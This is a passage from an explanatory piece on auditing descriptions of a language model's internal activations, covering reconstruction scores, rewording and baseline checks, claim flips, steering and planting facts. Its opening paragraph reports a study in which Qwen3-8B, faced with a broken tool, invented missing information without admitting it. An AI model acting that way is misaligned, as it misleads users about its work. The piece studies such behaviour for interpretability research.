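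Bazzani and Mossing ran one test without planting anything. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented the missing information without admitting it. Some descriptions of the activations at the invented text contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without an invention, the descriptions falsely suggested one only about 1% of the time. But a careful reader could also tell from the transcript that no tool had supplied the information, so the descriptions may reflect the text as much as any awareness the model had of inventing it.

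Their other test checks whether the descriptions reveal a known cause of a model's answer. Qwen3-8B read 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the square and asked again. If the model now answered correctly, the square had caused the error. The descriptions didn't get better at revealing this after the first 100 rounds of training, and improvements to the system that helped on most other tests didn't help here. The researchers suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better descriptions of single activations won't supply that information.

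### One description, seven checks

The description of a user asking about trademark compliance, from Denamganaï's line-ups, shows how the checks fit together. It contained nine claims, and the rival description differed only in saying "copyright" instead of "trademark". The scores that follow are invented.

Suppose the original description gives an FVE of 0.70. An unrelated model rewords it, writing that the user "wants to follow the rules on registered brand names", and the FVE is 0.69. The auditor may conclude that the reader doesn't rely on the exact wording. An independent reader then scores 0.68 with the original description, so a reader that shares no private code with the verbalizer can use nearly all the information in the description. But that conclusion applies to the nine claims together, and a single word could still have an odd meaning.

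The next check is an input-only baseline. A reader trained on the last dozen tokens of the transcript scores 0.60, so copied text could account for most of the score. If the user asked how to register a brand name, the transcript also shows that "trademark" is true and "copyright" is false. An auditor who only wants to know what the user asked needs no further checks, and didn't need the autoencoder. The baseline doesn't show whether the activation held the fact that the question was about trademarks.

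The FVE is 0.699 with the rival account, only slightly lower than with the true account. If the reader prefers the true account 60% of the time, its preference should raise the auditor's confidence that the activation favours "trademark" from 50% to at most 60%.

The same edit is also a claim flip. The 0.001 fall in FVE is too small to matter, so the auditor may conclude that the good reconstruction gives this claim almost no support. If the FVE had fallen to 0.60 with both readers, that would have been good evidence that the activation held something that the word "trademark" conveys in plain English.

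Steering with this edit would be unwise because the two reconstructions are almost identical. The small difference between them may be mostly noise, which scaling would amplify. The auditor could instead replace the activation with one from a matching conversation about copyright. If the model then starts to explain how the law protects books and software, and an activation from a conversation about tax doesn't have that effect, the auditor may conclude that the activation influences which area of law the model discusses. If the answer doesn't change, the claim about what this activation holds could still be true, because the model may hold the same information at another layer or position.

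Researchers can plant facts in a model to learn how far to trust descriptions like this one, though that doesn't test this description itself. As in the proposed test of Alice Tarn's nationality, they could train two copies of the model to hold different beliefs, here about whether an invented company's legal dispute concerns a trademark or a copyright. If the descriptions named the right kind of dispute for 80% of such companies, the auditor could use that figure as an estimate of how often similar claims are right, at least in models altered this way.

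Suppose the description makes a tenth claim, that the model briefly considered whether the user was a lawyer and dismissed the idea. Whether or not this claim is true, a good rewording preserves it and an independent reader can understand it. The transcript doesn't show whether it is true. Researchers could write a rival account in which the model considered whether the user was a student, but they wouldn't know which account was true. Flipping the claim might show that the reconstruction depends on the word "lawyer", but that could be because the conversation is about law. To plant such a case, researchers would need a model that had considered an idea and dismissed it, and they have no independent way to confirm that.

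An intervention needs a prediction to test, and this claim doesn't make one, because a model that had dismissed the idea might write the same answer as one that never had it. Šekrst and Geld would record the claim as a hypothesis, and it will remain one until someone can work out what the model would do differently if the claim were false.
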